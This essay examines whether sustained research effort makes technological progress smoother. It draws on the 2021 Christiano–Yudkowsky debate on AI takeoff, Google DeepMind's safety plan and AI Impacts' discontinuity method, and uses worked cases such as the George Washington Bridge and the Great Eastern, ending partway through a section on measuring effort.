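# Do heavily researched technologies improve more smoothly? Testing the claim against the historical record

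## What the claim says and why it might be true

Technology forecasters try to predict how quickly a machine, material or method will improve. They usually pick a metric, such as the top speed of aircraft or the price of a unit of light, and follow it over time. Some metrics improve in small, fairly regular steps, while others barely move for decades and then jump well beyond the earlier trend.

One proposed explanation for why some technologies improve smoothly and others jump is effort, meaning the money, people and time that go into improving them. On this account, a technology improves smoothly if effort stays high or grows steadily for many years, and jumps happen mostly in technologies that few people were trying to improve or that engineers developed for one use and then applied to another. The idea is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. The largest survey of historical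 jumps, which Katja Grace published in 2020, left open whether effort explains them.

### The 2021 debate

The most thorough discussion of the claim came in a debate about AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI), met on a Discord chat server on 14 September 2021, according to *MIRI Conversations*. They disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected this change to be continuous, while Yudkowsky expected it to be much more abrupt. They discussed the history of other technologies because Christiano's case relied on it.

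A week into the exchange, Christiano argued roughly that big jumps are rare, and that they become much rarer as a technology grows more important. By then it looks less like an invention that a few individuals are tinkering with and more like an industry, with many firms and large budgets. Inventions usually have little effect at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered to travel or trade, and aviation was turning into an industry while that happened. Christiano thought so few people had been working on flight because the first planes were never going to be worth much. So neglected technologies tend to have low stakes, and the jumps that neglect allows tend to have small effects.

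Nuclear weapons were the hard case for the claim, and Christiano treated them as the outer limit of what the historical record makes plausible. He pointed out that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for something like 35% of the world's spending on munitions. This only partly defends the claim, because it also means that a very well-funded project produced a jump. That jump is consistent with the claim only because the funding arrived suddenly instead of building up over decades.

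Yudkowsky's main answer was that people who like smooth graphs can select the industries and metrics that produce them. For example, the destructive power of a single bomb leapt in 1945, but someone could plot destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry, and that graph might show no jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, gives an invented example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Someone who later finds the right metric will see the same steady growth in both years.

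Christiano replied that people had looked at all the examples they could find, rather than handpicking smooth ones, and that almost none resembled the kind of jump Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky had two further examples. One was world economic output, which Yudkowsky called about the smoothest metric that nobody could accuse of being handpicked. It adds up more small things than almost any other number, and the production chains behind it are full of bottlenecks, so a leap in one component hardly moves the total. Defenders of the claim use nearly the same reasoning, but Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion, that a smooth total is little evidence of whether the technologies inside it are smooth. The other example was financial markets, which were falling that week on news about Evergrande, a Chinese property company, despite all the attention that traders pay to them. This example seems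 weaker, because an asset's price is a forecast, whereas a technology's performance accumulates from work that people have already done. If traders forecast well, only surprises move prices, so heavy effort should leave price changes erratic.

The debate lacked a rule for choosing cases. Astral Codex Ten calls the result "reference class tennis": Christiano cited computers, ships and the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky answered with Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers. The word "neglected" raises a similar problem. In 1903 few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was moderately crowded. After a jump, a defender of the claim can nearly always define the field narrowly enough that hardly anyone was working in it. A fair test therefore has to fix the metric and the boundary of the field before anyone looks at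 the outcome. One form of Christiano's claim is falsifiable, though. It would be wrong if uncrowded technologies often and suddenly overtook the best existing method at tasks that many people care about.

### The Google DeepMind version

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety plan Google DeepMind published four years later, gives a more detailed argument. It argues that large jumps are rare in "highly optimized domains", meaning fields where people put significant effort into improving some variable. According to the paper, as effort grows, research divides into many smaller streams, each of which tackles a subproblem. The effect of a leap in one stream on the whole field then depends on how the subproblems fit together.

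Some subproblems are complements, so each limits the usefulness of the rest. Suppose a manufacturing process has five stages that cost the same. Even if an inventor makes one stage free, the total cost falls by only 20%, and the other four stages become the bottleneck. Other subproblems are substitutes, which offer alternative routes to the same gain. Overall progress on these is the sum of many contributions, and it varies less than the individual contributions do, as long as they aren't all large in the same years.

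Shah and colleagues add that researchers find the easiest improvements first, so in a well-worked field a single insight that brings a huge improvement becomes harder to find, even within one subproblem. Sorting a list by comparing its items is an extreme case. Mathematicians have proved a lower limit on the number of comparisons that any such method needs, and well-known methods already come close to it, so no large jump on that metric is possible.

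Shah and colleagues cite the low base rate of large jumps in Grace's survey as evidence. This rate supports the view that large jumps are uncommon in general, but showing that research effort makes them uncommon would also require knowing how often they happen in neglected fields.

The claim's proponents make an exception for paradigm shifts. A sufficiently radical change of approach could bring new subproblems and a different rate of progress, which would make the old field's record a poor guide. They also think a radically different technique within the same paradigm could produce a jump, but consider this unlikely. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the claim much less useful for forecasting, since the jumps people most want to know about often come with a new paradigm.

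Shah and colleagues assume continuity relative to inputs such as research effort and computing power, and explicitly do not assume it relative to calendar time. If a government multiplies a field's budget by fifty and the metric shoots up, the graph will show a jump when progress is plotted against years, but may not when it is plotted against cumulative spending. This matters a good deal for testing the claim, because most historical data include dates but not spending.

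Whether the claim is true affects how much warning people will get of advances in AI, which now receives enormous research effort. If sustained effort makes progress smoother, developers can test safeguards on current systems and plan a modest distance ahead. Otherwise, the safeguards may have to work the first time on a system far more capable than any before it.

### Three versions that data can separate

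"Smoother" can mean several things, and the same dataset could support one of them and refute another. It helps to give the versions names:

- **Frequency:** heavily researched technologies have fewer jumps per year.
- **Size:** their jumps are smaller.
- **Share:** a smaller part of their total progress comes from jumps.

In a hypothetical example, two technologies each improve over a century. The neglected one improves by 1% a year and once jumps tenfold. The heavily researched one improves by 20% a year and doubles overnight five times. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compounding gains, the tenfold jump makes up about 70% of the neglected technology's progress, while the five doublings make up about 16% of the other's. The size and share versions of the claim are therefore true of this pair, but the frequency version is false because the heavily researched technology has five jumps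 and the neglected one has one.

Even that verdict depends on whether jumps are measured by their size or by the years of ordinary progress they equal. At 20% a year, a doubling equals less than four years of progress, so someone who measures jumps in years might not count it. The neglected technology's tenfold leap equals about 230 years of progress at its own slower rate.

The people who make the claim move between these versions. Christiano has said that jumps get rarer as a technology becomes more like an industry, which is about frequency, and also that surprising leaps account for a very small share of total technological progress. Shah and colleagues say that "large" jumps are rare, which mixes frequency with size. That makes sense for their purposes, because they can accept sudden improvements in AI as long as these are not too large, not too frequent and confined to narrow abilities.

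### Someone builds a slightly worse version first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the first reason to expect heavily researched technologies to improve smoothly. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to work out than the better one, so someone will probably build the worse version first, and an even worse one before that.

When more people work on a technology, competition gives them a reason to sell intermediate improvements. For example, the route from today's product to one ten times better might run through designs that are two, three and five times better. A lone inventor may work through all of these without selling any, so the public record shows a single tenfold jump. If fifty firms are on the same route, the first to reach the twofold design can make money from it, and a firm that waits for the tenfold design loses customers in the meantime. The public record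 then includes the intermediate designs as well as the tenfold one.

The effort has to be aimed at the metric in question (directed effort). In a hypothetical example from Astral Codex Ten, a company spends years designing brilliant products but, through an oversight, has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. The company had been working hard all along, but not on selling. Christiano explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans in the same way. He argues that evolution gradually changes the traits that selection is acting on but can change others very fast, and that selection was hardly acting on the ability to build technology among chimpanzees' ancestors.

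The argument holds only if the worse version is useful, and sometimes it isn't. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes 0.999 further splittings on average but grows if it causes 1.001. A slightly worse reactor certainly existed before the first working one, perhaps an hour before, but it couldn't supply useful power. A commenter under *Foom and Doom 1*, a 2025 essay on sudden AI progress, makes a related point about copying. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

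Christiano granted that secrecy can also make steady improvement look like a jump to outsiders, since a large private project can put in, say, twenty person-years of work before announcing anything. Christiano thought such cases were becoming rarer, but to a historian working from public records, they would look exactly like failures of the claim.

*Foom and Doom 1* predicts an abrupt AI takeoff, but concedes that it is rather rare for a technology with extreme profit potential to make a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. It lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, the redesigned "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The concession carries some weight because it runs against the paper's own position. Not all of the exceptions are clear-cut, however. Luggage makers had strong commercial reasons to try wheels,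 so whether the suitcase was neglected depends on whether neglect is measured by the money in the luggage trade or by the hours people spent thinking about how to move a suitcase.

A reply to the same essay extends Christiano's point to new paradigms: they too should appear first in a weak form, which people can combine with older methods. If a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it later, observers can watch its performance catch up, though this warning may not come in time.

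### Luck averages out across many streams

The second reason is statistical. Shah and colleagues give it in words, and the arithmetic behind it is short.

Suppose that $n$ equal streams of research each add a gain to the metric every year. Each gain has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual measure of how far individual years stray from the mean. Suppose also that $\sigma = \mu$, so a stream's luck in a given year is as big as its average gain. The total gain then has mean $n\mu$. If the streams are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to $n\sigma^2$, so the total has standard deviation $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. Its spread relative to its mean is

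$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}{n\mu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For one stream that is 100%. For a hundred it is 10%.

Real streams aren't independent. Laboratories buy the same instruments, read the same journals and lose their funding in the same recession. If every pair of streams has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total picks up $n(n-1)$ extra terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, and the relative spread becomes

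$$\frac{\sqrt{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}}{n\mu} = \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The second term under the root shrinks as the field grows. The first stays where it is.

| Number of streams | Independent | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 38% | 53% |
| 100 | 10% | 24% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 23% | 45% |

With $\rho = 0.2$, the relative spread never falls below about 45%, the same as for five independent streams, however many teams join. Nearly all of the smoothing happens early, and going from a hundred teams to a thousand barely reduces the spread.

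Research spending is therefore only a rough proxy for $n$ and $\rho$, the factors that determine how smooth progress is. A budget that funds a hundred rival approaches raises $n$, but the same budget spent on one giant project may leave $n$ at one. If every team pursues the same fashionable idea, $\rho$ rises. A test that uses only spending data could miss the effect even if it is real.

If gains follow a bell curve, a very large field would have almost no jumps even with the floor of 45%, though it would still have good and bad years. A single stream would make at least three times its average annual progress about once in 44 years, while a very large field with $\rho = 0.2$ would do so about once in 260,000 years.

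The weak point in this argument is its assumption of a bell curve. The value of innovations may be heavy-tailed, with a few rare ones worth more than all the rest together, and a commenter under *Foom and Doom 1* notes that this possibility keeps the case for gradual progress from being conclusive. For example, suppose each stream adds one unit in an ordinary year and, about once in 10,000 years, produces a breakthrough worth 10,000 units.

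A field with one stream has a breakthrough about once every 10,000 years, and each breakthrough equals 10,000 years of the field's ordinary progress. With 100 streams, a breakthrough comes about once a century and equals a century of ordinary progress. With 10,000 streams, one comes about every year and equals about a year of progress, so the jumps no longer stand out from the trend. Averaging therefore does smooth progress eventually, but only once there are about as many streams as there are years between breakthroughs in a single stream. Until then, extra effort makes jumps more frequent. A historian with three centuries of data would most likely see no jumps in the one-stream field and perhaps three in the 100-stream field, and would conclude that effort causes jumps.

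Here too, some versions of the claim are true and others are false. The size version is true between one stream and a hundred, since breakthroughs shrink from 10,000 years' worth of progress to 100. The frequency version is backwards, since breakthroughs become more frequent. The share version is false because breakthroughs supply half of all progress in both fields.

### The rival prediction

Effort could also speed up progress and make its steps larger. This would happen if more money mostly made each stream bigger. Ten times the budget would then produce ten times the average gain and ten times the variation around it, so the relative spread would stay the same.

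Effort can also increase suddenly. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky described a prototype whose exciting result leads a company's board to invest $100 million, which makes the early success larger. Christiano accepted that a rapid rise in investment could speed up progress, and said that things are easier to improve when people haven't yet spent much on them. On that view, a field where people already spend all they can afford has little room for such a surge.

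The averaging argument and the rival prediction both imply bigger yearly swings in absolute terms. Suppose that effort raises a field's average yearly gain from 1 unit to 100, and that the standard deviation starts at 1 unit. The standard deviation rises to 10 units if the extra effort goes into a hundred independent streams, and to 100 units if it makes one stream a hundred times larger. A finding that fast-moving, well-funded technologies also swing more widely from year to year is therefore compatible with both. The way to distinguish them is to check whether the swings grow more slowly than the average gain, as the averaging argument predicts.

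## Measure the size of a jump

People can disagree about whether the same graph contains a jump, so a test of the claim needs a rule that turns each advance into a number. The best-documented rule comes from AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's survey. It measures how many years ahead of the earlier trend an advance arrived. The usual statistical approach measures how unusual the advance was compared with the ordinary scatter in the data. The two methods can rank the same two events in opposite orders.

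### The AI Impacts procedure

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps as the group followed them in December 2019.

Researchers start by choosing a metric. A new cotton gin, for example, might be a leap in the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day but an ordinary improvement in the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries. The group favoured metrics that had data and where someone suspected a jump. It left out metrics contrived to contain one, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street.

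They then collect record values, meaning the best known value at each date. If sources give a range, they take the low end.

Next, they extrapolate the trend that preceded each new record. They assume the trend is linear or exponential unless the data clearly follow another curve, and they lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They calculate the average rate of progress from the first and last points of the period they choose, rather than from a line of best fit. They need at least two earlier records to establish a trend for comparison.

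They convert the advance into years of progress at the earlier rate and subtract the years that actually passed. If the old record $m_0$ dates from year $t_0$, the new record $m_1$ from year $t_1$, and the metric had been improving by $r$ a year, the size of the jump is

$$J = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

In AI Impacts' example, a metric that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so $J$ is 100 − 5 = 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

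Because of the subtraction, a metric that doesn't improve for a century and then catches up to the trend all at once scores zero. This makes sense for finding advances that ran ahead of the trend. It is awkward for testing the effort claim, because that pattern isn't smooth and is roughly what one might expect of a neglected technology.

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if $J$ is at least ten years, and a large one if $J$ is at least a hundred. Finally, a researcher judges whether the new record lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. If it does, the discontinuity is called "robust". This judgment is subjective, but it is needed because a noisy or patchy series can produce a very large $J$ even when the new record is unsurprising. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected that more checking might change one or two entries on the list of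 ten large robust discontinuities, and would have been surprised if it changed more than three.

### The George Washington Bridge

The longest bridge span in the world was 577 feet in 1826, when the Menai Suspension Bridge opened in Wales. By 1929 the record was 1,850 feet, and in 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York raised it to 3,501 feet.

The record had grown by 1,273 feet in 103 years, a linear trend of about 12.4 feet a year. The new bridge added 1,651 feet, which is about 134 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the two years that had passed gives a jump of 132 years.

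On an exponential trend, the record had grown by about 1.13% a year. The new bridge was 1.89 times as long as the old record, an increase that would take about 56 years at that rate. Subtracting the two years that actually passed leaves 54. This is smaller than the linear figure because the exponential trend was already adding about 21 feet a year by 1929.

The AI Impacts researchers weren't sure which trend was right, so they gave the linear figure a weight of 60% and the exponential figure 40%. The weighted average is 101 years, just over the threshold for "large", while a geometric average with the same weights is 92 years, just under it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports the linear figure, 132 years.

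The starting date matters even more. Dating the start of a slower period to the Brooklyn Bridge, at 1,594 feet in 1883, gives a linear jump of 295 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that the history of bridge spans is close to neither a straight line nor an exponential, and that the sizes of its jumps depend heavily on the choice of trend. The George Washington Bridge was almost certainly a jump, since it nearly doubled the record in two years. But a comparison between technologies shouldn't put much weight on whether a jump was worth 90 years or 130, and it should use the same convention for every technology.

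### The Great Eastern

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is a more extreme case. Its capacity was 22,990 tons, according to an old formula that estimates a ship's capacity from its length and width. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long data series for civilian ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This seems reasonable, because the largest ship in the world in 1855, the *Persia*, was only about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships.

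Measured against an exponential trend in warship size, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead in tonnage and 407 in displacement (the ship's weight). But the warships' growth rate had been rising, so a hyperbola fits them better. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when ships would become infinitely large. Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in displacement.

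The table suggests that the jump was real. It covers four curves drawn through the same two data points, a 1,522-ton warship from 1637 and a 3,853-ton warship from 1855.

| Trend assumed | Tonnage expected in 1858 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,885 | 1,787 years |
| Exponential | 3,903 | 416 years |
| Hyperbola in 1/tonnage | 3,936 | 115 years |
| Hyperbola in 1/tonnage³ | 4,167 | 11 years |

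All four curves predict a ship of roughly 4,000 tons for 1858, and the *Great Eastern* was between 5.5 and 5.9 times the predicted size. The curves differ much more in how long it would otherwise have taken to reach 23,000 tons. On a curve that reaches infinity in 1869, the wait can't be longer than 11 years for a ship of any size. A ship only twice as large as the 1855 warship would have scored more than nine years on such a curve, and one a thousand times the size of the *Great Eastern* would have scored 11.

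AI Impacts also chose the hyperbola with hindsight, after looking at data that run to 1876. Later history counts against it as a forecast, since nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, which uses length instead of tonnage, puts the jump at about 40 years. That seems a more sensible estimate of how early the ship was than 400 or 11 years.

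### A random walk with drift

The statistical approach starts from a model of ordinary progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used one to forecast the costs of 53 technologies. Let $y$ be the logarithm of the metric. Each year it changes by

$$\Delta y = \mu + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu$, the drift, is the average yearly improvement. The noise averages zero, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the technology's volatility. (For costs, an improvement is a fall, so the signs flip.) An advance then gets the score

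$$z = \frac{\Delta y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which it beat the average. If $\tau$ years have passed since the last observation, the expected change is $\mu\tau$ and the typical scatter is $\sigma\sqrt{\tau}$.

The model is called a random walk because the effects of shocks last. After an unusually good year, the next forecast starts from the new level, whereas the more traditional model assumes the technology will fall back towards a fixed trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. AI Impacts' method is similar in that it measures each advance from the last record.

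Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have to come from data before the suspected jump, because a big jump would inflate the estimate of $\sigma$ and so lower its own score. Short histories make the estimates unreliable, and Farmer and Lafond derive a correction for this. With $m$ earlier yearly changes, the scatter becomes $\sigma\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}$, and the score follows Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. When $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are estimated from five earlier changes, chance alone produces a score of 3 or more about once in 50 tries, compared with about once in 740 if they were known exactly.

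The bridge records from 1826 to 1929 give a drift of 0.0113 a year and a volatility of about 0.058. Over two years, the expected change was 0.023 with a scatter of 0.082. The actual change with the George Washington Bridge was 0.638, so its score is about 7.5. The same calculation gives the *Great Eastern* a score of about 60. Using the cubic hyperbola's prediction of 4,167 tons instead of the exponential's cuts the *Great Eastern*'s jump from 416 years to 11, but only lowers its score to about 57.

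These scores can't be reliably converted into odds. Records can only go up, so their changes can't follow a bell curve exactly, and a score of 60 mostly means that the ship wasn't a chance result of the usual process.

### Why the two measures disagree

On an exponential trend, the AI Impacts formula can be rearranged so that it looks almost the same as the statistical one:

$$J = \frac{\Delta y - \mu\tau}{\mu} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{\Delta y - \mu\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}$$

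Both measures start with the part of the advance that the trend doesn't explain. AI Impacts divides it by the usual speed of progress, and the random-walk score divides it by the usual scatter.

Consider an invented loom that improves slowly and erratically, and an invented battery that improves quickly and steadily. Each has one unusually good year.

| | Drift $\mu$ | Volatility $\sigma$ | Advance in the good year | $J$ | $z$ |
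|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loom | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 25 years | 2.5 |
| Battery | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2 years | 8 |

The loom had a discontinuity under the AI Impacts rule but not with a cutoff of $z = 3$, while the battery had one only with the $z = 3$ cutoff.

When jumps are measured in years of progress, technologies that improve quickly need a larger improvement to count as the same size of jump. To register a ten-year discontinuity in a single year, the loom has to improve by about 12%, while the battery has to become nine times better. If effort speeds up progress, this measure biases a survey in favour of the claim, because the survey will tend to find fewer jumps in well-funded fields even if those fields are no smoother in any other sense.

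The random-walk score has a different weakness, which is that it measures each change against the technology's own volatility, $\sigma$. If a technology often makes large jumps, its $\sigma$ is high and those jumps get ordinary scores. If the noise follows a bell curve, every technology has the same share of years with a score above 3, however erratic its progress. The score therefore identifies years that are unusual for a given technology, but finding out which technologies improve more smoothly requires comparing their volatilities. The cost data are suited to that comparison because they include yearly figures.

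### Jumps in level and changes in growth rate

A technology can also switch to a faster rate of progress without a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has examples of each change alone and of both together. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size followed by little further growth. Land speed records went from gaining 1.8 mph a year to gaining 164 mph a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but no record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance) made a 140-year jump in 1987, and its growth also went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

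Grace noticed that 15 of the survey's 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. The method may account for part of the overlap. AI Impacts doesn't usually adopt a faster trend until it has seen two jumps in a row, so it scores the first records of a new growth period against the old rate. Suppose a metric gains one unit a year for a century and then ten units a year, with a new record every three years. The first two records after the change score 27 and 21 years, so both count as discontinuities, even though the only change was a faster growth rate. With a new record every year, the first would score nine years and wouldn't count.

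The random-walk score tends to err in the opposite direction. If a technology has a volatility of 0.1 and its drift doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, its average score rises from zero to one. No single year would necessarily stand out, so the change could go unnoticed for some time.

Changes in growth rate need their own test. A common one is the Chow test, which checks whether two trend lines fit the data much better than one. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, applies it at every possible break date with at least three AI models on each side. It fits separate lines to the logarithm of its metric before and after each date, then keeps the date that improves the fit most. Because a search over many dates will always find some apparent break, the study repeats the whole scan on 3,000 artificial series with no break and measures how often an equally large improvement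 arises by chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also looks for a break, in a combined measure of AI ability, and finds one in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling the study had set as its threshold.

A jump in level can also produce a significant Chow test result, because the second fitted line can be higher than the first even if their slopes are the same. The gap between the two lines at the break date is the jump in level, and the difference between their slopes is the change in growth rate.

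### First appearances

Some metrics start at zero. When a company makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) treats these jumps separately, because every metric that starts at zero has exactly one such jump, and it has no trend to break.

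Leaving them out could hide something important, because a new technology sometimes arrives already powerful. AI Impacts replies that if the new technology matters, people were probably pursuing the same end by other means, so a broader metric will show the jump. For example, nuclear bombs have no history before 1945, but explosive power per unit of weight does. It had risen from about half that of TNT to about twice that over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT. The broader metric is usually the right one for the effort claim, particularly when engineers developed a technology for one purpose and moved it to another. The measure of effort then has to be equally broad and include the money spent on the older methods.

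### Matching the measure to the claim

The random-walk score is better for testing the frequency version of the claim because its cutoff doesn't automatically become harder to reach as a technology speeds up. The researcher should fix the cutoff in advance, divide the number of jumps by the years observed, and report each technology's volatility alongside the result, so that a technology with constantly erratic progress isn't mistaken for a smooth one.

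The simplest measure for the size version of the claim is how many times better the result was than the trend predicted. That was about 1.85 times for the George Washington Bridge and at least 5.5 times for the *Great Eastern*. Measuring the jump in years of progress is more useful when the concern is lost warning time, as it often is in the debate about AI, but the figure should be reported with the trend used to calculate it.

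The share version requires adding up the unexplained part of every jump, on the logarithmic scale, and dividing the sum by the technology's total progress, so neither score is enough. The George Washington Bridge alone accounted for about a third of the growth in the longest bridge span between 1826 and 1931.

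## Estimate how much effort a technology received

Testing the claim also requires a figure for effort, which is usually harder to find than a record of progress. People recorded the length of the world's longest bridge, for example, but not how many people were trying to build a longer one. A historian has to estimate effort from evidence such as budgets, staff lists and patents.

### From spending to researchers

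Research spending is the most direct measure, and it covers equipment and materials as well as people. But a million dollars bought far more research in 1950 than it does now. The best-known way to handle this comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of whether research has become less productive. They divide research spending $R$ by the wage $w$ of highly educated workers:

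$$S = \frac{R}{w}$$

The result, $S$, is the "effective number of researchers", meaning the number a budget could hire if all of it went on salaries. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example. Suppose scientists earn $20,000 a year in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after adjusting for inflation, while an industry's research budget grows from $20 million to $80 million. The budget could hire 1,000 scientists in either year, so effort hasn't changed. If half the money goes on laboratories, the industry employs 500 scientists in each year, but $S$ is still 1,000.

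Bloom and colleagues then treat a technology's growth rate as research productivity multiplied by the effective number of researchers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by the same factor.

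No chip company publishes what it spends on fitting more transistors onto a chip. Bloom and colleagues estimated this spending by multiplying the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies by the share of each company's patents that fell in the semiconductor class (*Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, 2019). In a broader version, they counted the full research budgets of specialists such as Intel and used patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM.

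The result depends heavily on which companies the estimate includes. In an earlier draft, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) put the increase at 78-fold instead of 18-fold. That draft left out AT&T, IBM, Toshiba and a dozen other large firms whose chip research was hard to separate from the rest of their work. It also counted fixed shares of the research at Motorola (21%) and Texas Instruments (50%). AT&T and IBM were important in early chip research, so leaving them out understated the research done in 1971. If the draft's total for 2014 was about right, its total for 1971 was too low by a factor of more than four.

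This correction hardly affects the conclusion that research productivity fell, because an 18-fold fall is still very large. It matters more for the claim about effort, because a historian using the draft could have classed semiconductors in 1971 as lightly researched.

The blog Nintil raises the related question of how much of the result is due to Intel alone. In the draft's figures, Intel accounted for 2.7% of total research effort in 1971, and its effort grew 1,265-fold by 2014. These numbers imply that Intel's share had reached about 44% by then, and that effort at all other companies combined grew about 45-fold. Intel therefore explains much of the increase, but far from all of it.

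Corn is Bloom and colleagues' other useful case. Average American yields of the four crops they studied, including corn, roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. According to the 2017 draft, the effective number of researchers working on better corn seed rose more than 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. But the data are patchy. For public research on corn seed, they had the split between research areas for only three years, 1969, 1984 and 1997, and filled the gaps with straight lines. That is good enough for measuring a 40-year trend, but if a government had doubled the seed programme in 1975 and cut it again in 1980, the surge wouldn't appear in the series.

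Some economists also object to dividing research spending by wages. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, call it perilous to assume that labour is the only input to research, especially over long periods. They adjusted American research spending with a price index for research instead, and found that effort grew about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues found a 23-fold increase from the 1930s to the 2000s, and when Alston and Pardey tried to reproduce that figure, they got 27. These estimates differ in what they count as research and in how they adjust for prices, but they are all of the same order of magnitude. The choice of price index distorts the estimate far less here than the choice of companies did in the semiconductor case.

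Spending data don't go back very far. Alston and Pardey's national series starts in 1929, with estimates back to 1890, and series for single technologies are usually shorter. The semiconductor figures start in 1971, the drug industry's survey of its own research in 1970, and the private crop data in 1960. A historian needs other evidence for nineteenth-century ships and bridges.

### Older and rougher records

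**Numbers of researchers** don't need adjusting for prices, but they leave out equipment and count a Nobel laureate the same as a new graduate. For the United States as a whole, headcounts and wage-adjusted spending have grown at very similar rates, which is some reassurance about both. The OECD's international counts start in 1981, and American estimates go back further. A headcount also depends on how the field is defined and which countries are included. The number of researchers in OECD countries has risen 3.4-fold since 1981, but many of the people now working on a given technology may be in China. Where no headcount exists, the number of scientific papers can be used instead, as Bloom and colleagues did for cancer and heart disease.

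**Patent** records go back much further, spanning hundreds of years, and patent counts correlate with research spending, according to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020). The paper also describes a way to assign patents to a technology without relying on keywords. Until 2015 the US patent office filed patents under two separate classification systems, and a patent counts towards a technology if it belongs to the right class in both. This method sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies.

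Patent counts omit work that inventors kept secret, including much military research, and firms in some industries patent far more readily than in others. The counts also partly measure results, because a breakthrough can set off a rush of patents. A historian using them to estimate effort would then see effort rise because of the breakthrough.

Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee in which technologies kept improving exponentially even where patent counts did not grow exponentially. They take this as a sign that long-run improvement doesn't depend on effort. It could equally mean that patents are a poor measure of effort. The semiconductor figures are some reason to suspect this, because steady improvement there required a huge increase in research.

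**Production volume** is an indirect measure. Some economists treat the total number of units ever made as a proxy for all the effort that went into a product, including small design changes and investment in better factories. Trade and tax records can extend the measure far into the past. It misses all effort before the first sale, which is its worst fault for testing the claim. If a laboratory spent twenty years and a lot of money developing a new engine, the production figures would show zero effort until the engine went on sale.

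**The number of competing firms** is the only measure here that gives some indication of how many separate attempts are under way. Business directories often make it possible to count firms in periods with no spending data. But a count gives a workshop with two employees the same weight as Intel, and it leaves out universities and government laboratories.

**Expert guesses** can cover any period and account for things nobody recorded, such as how seriously engineers of the time took a problem. They are also the easiest measure to bias. For example, the effort columns in AI Impacts' spreadsheet of technologies could be biased if the people who filled them in already knew which technologies had improved suddenly.

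### What a single total hides

Even a perfect figure for total spending would leave out three things that the arguments for the claim depend on.

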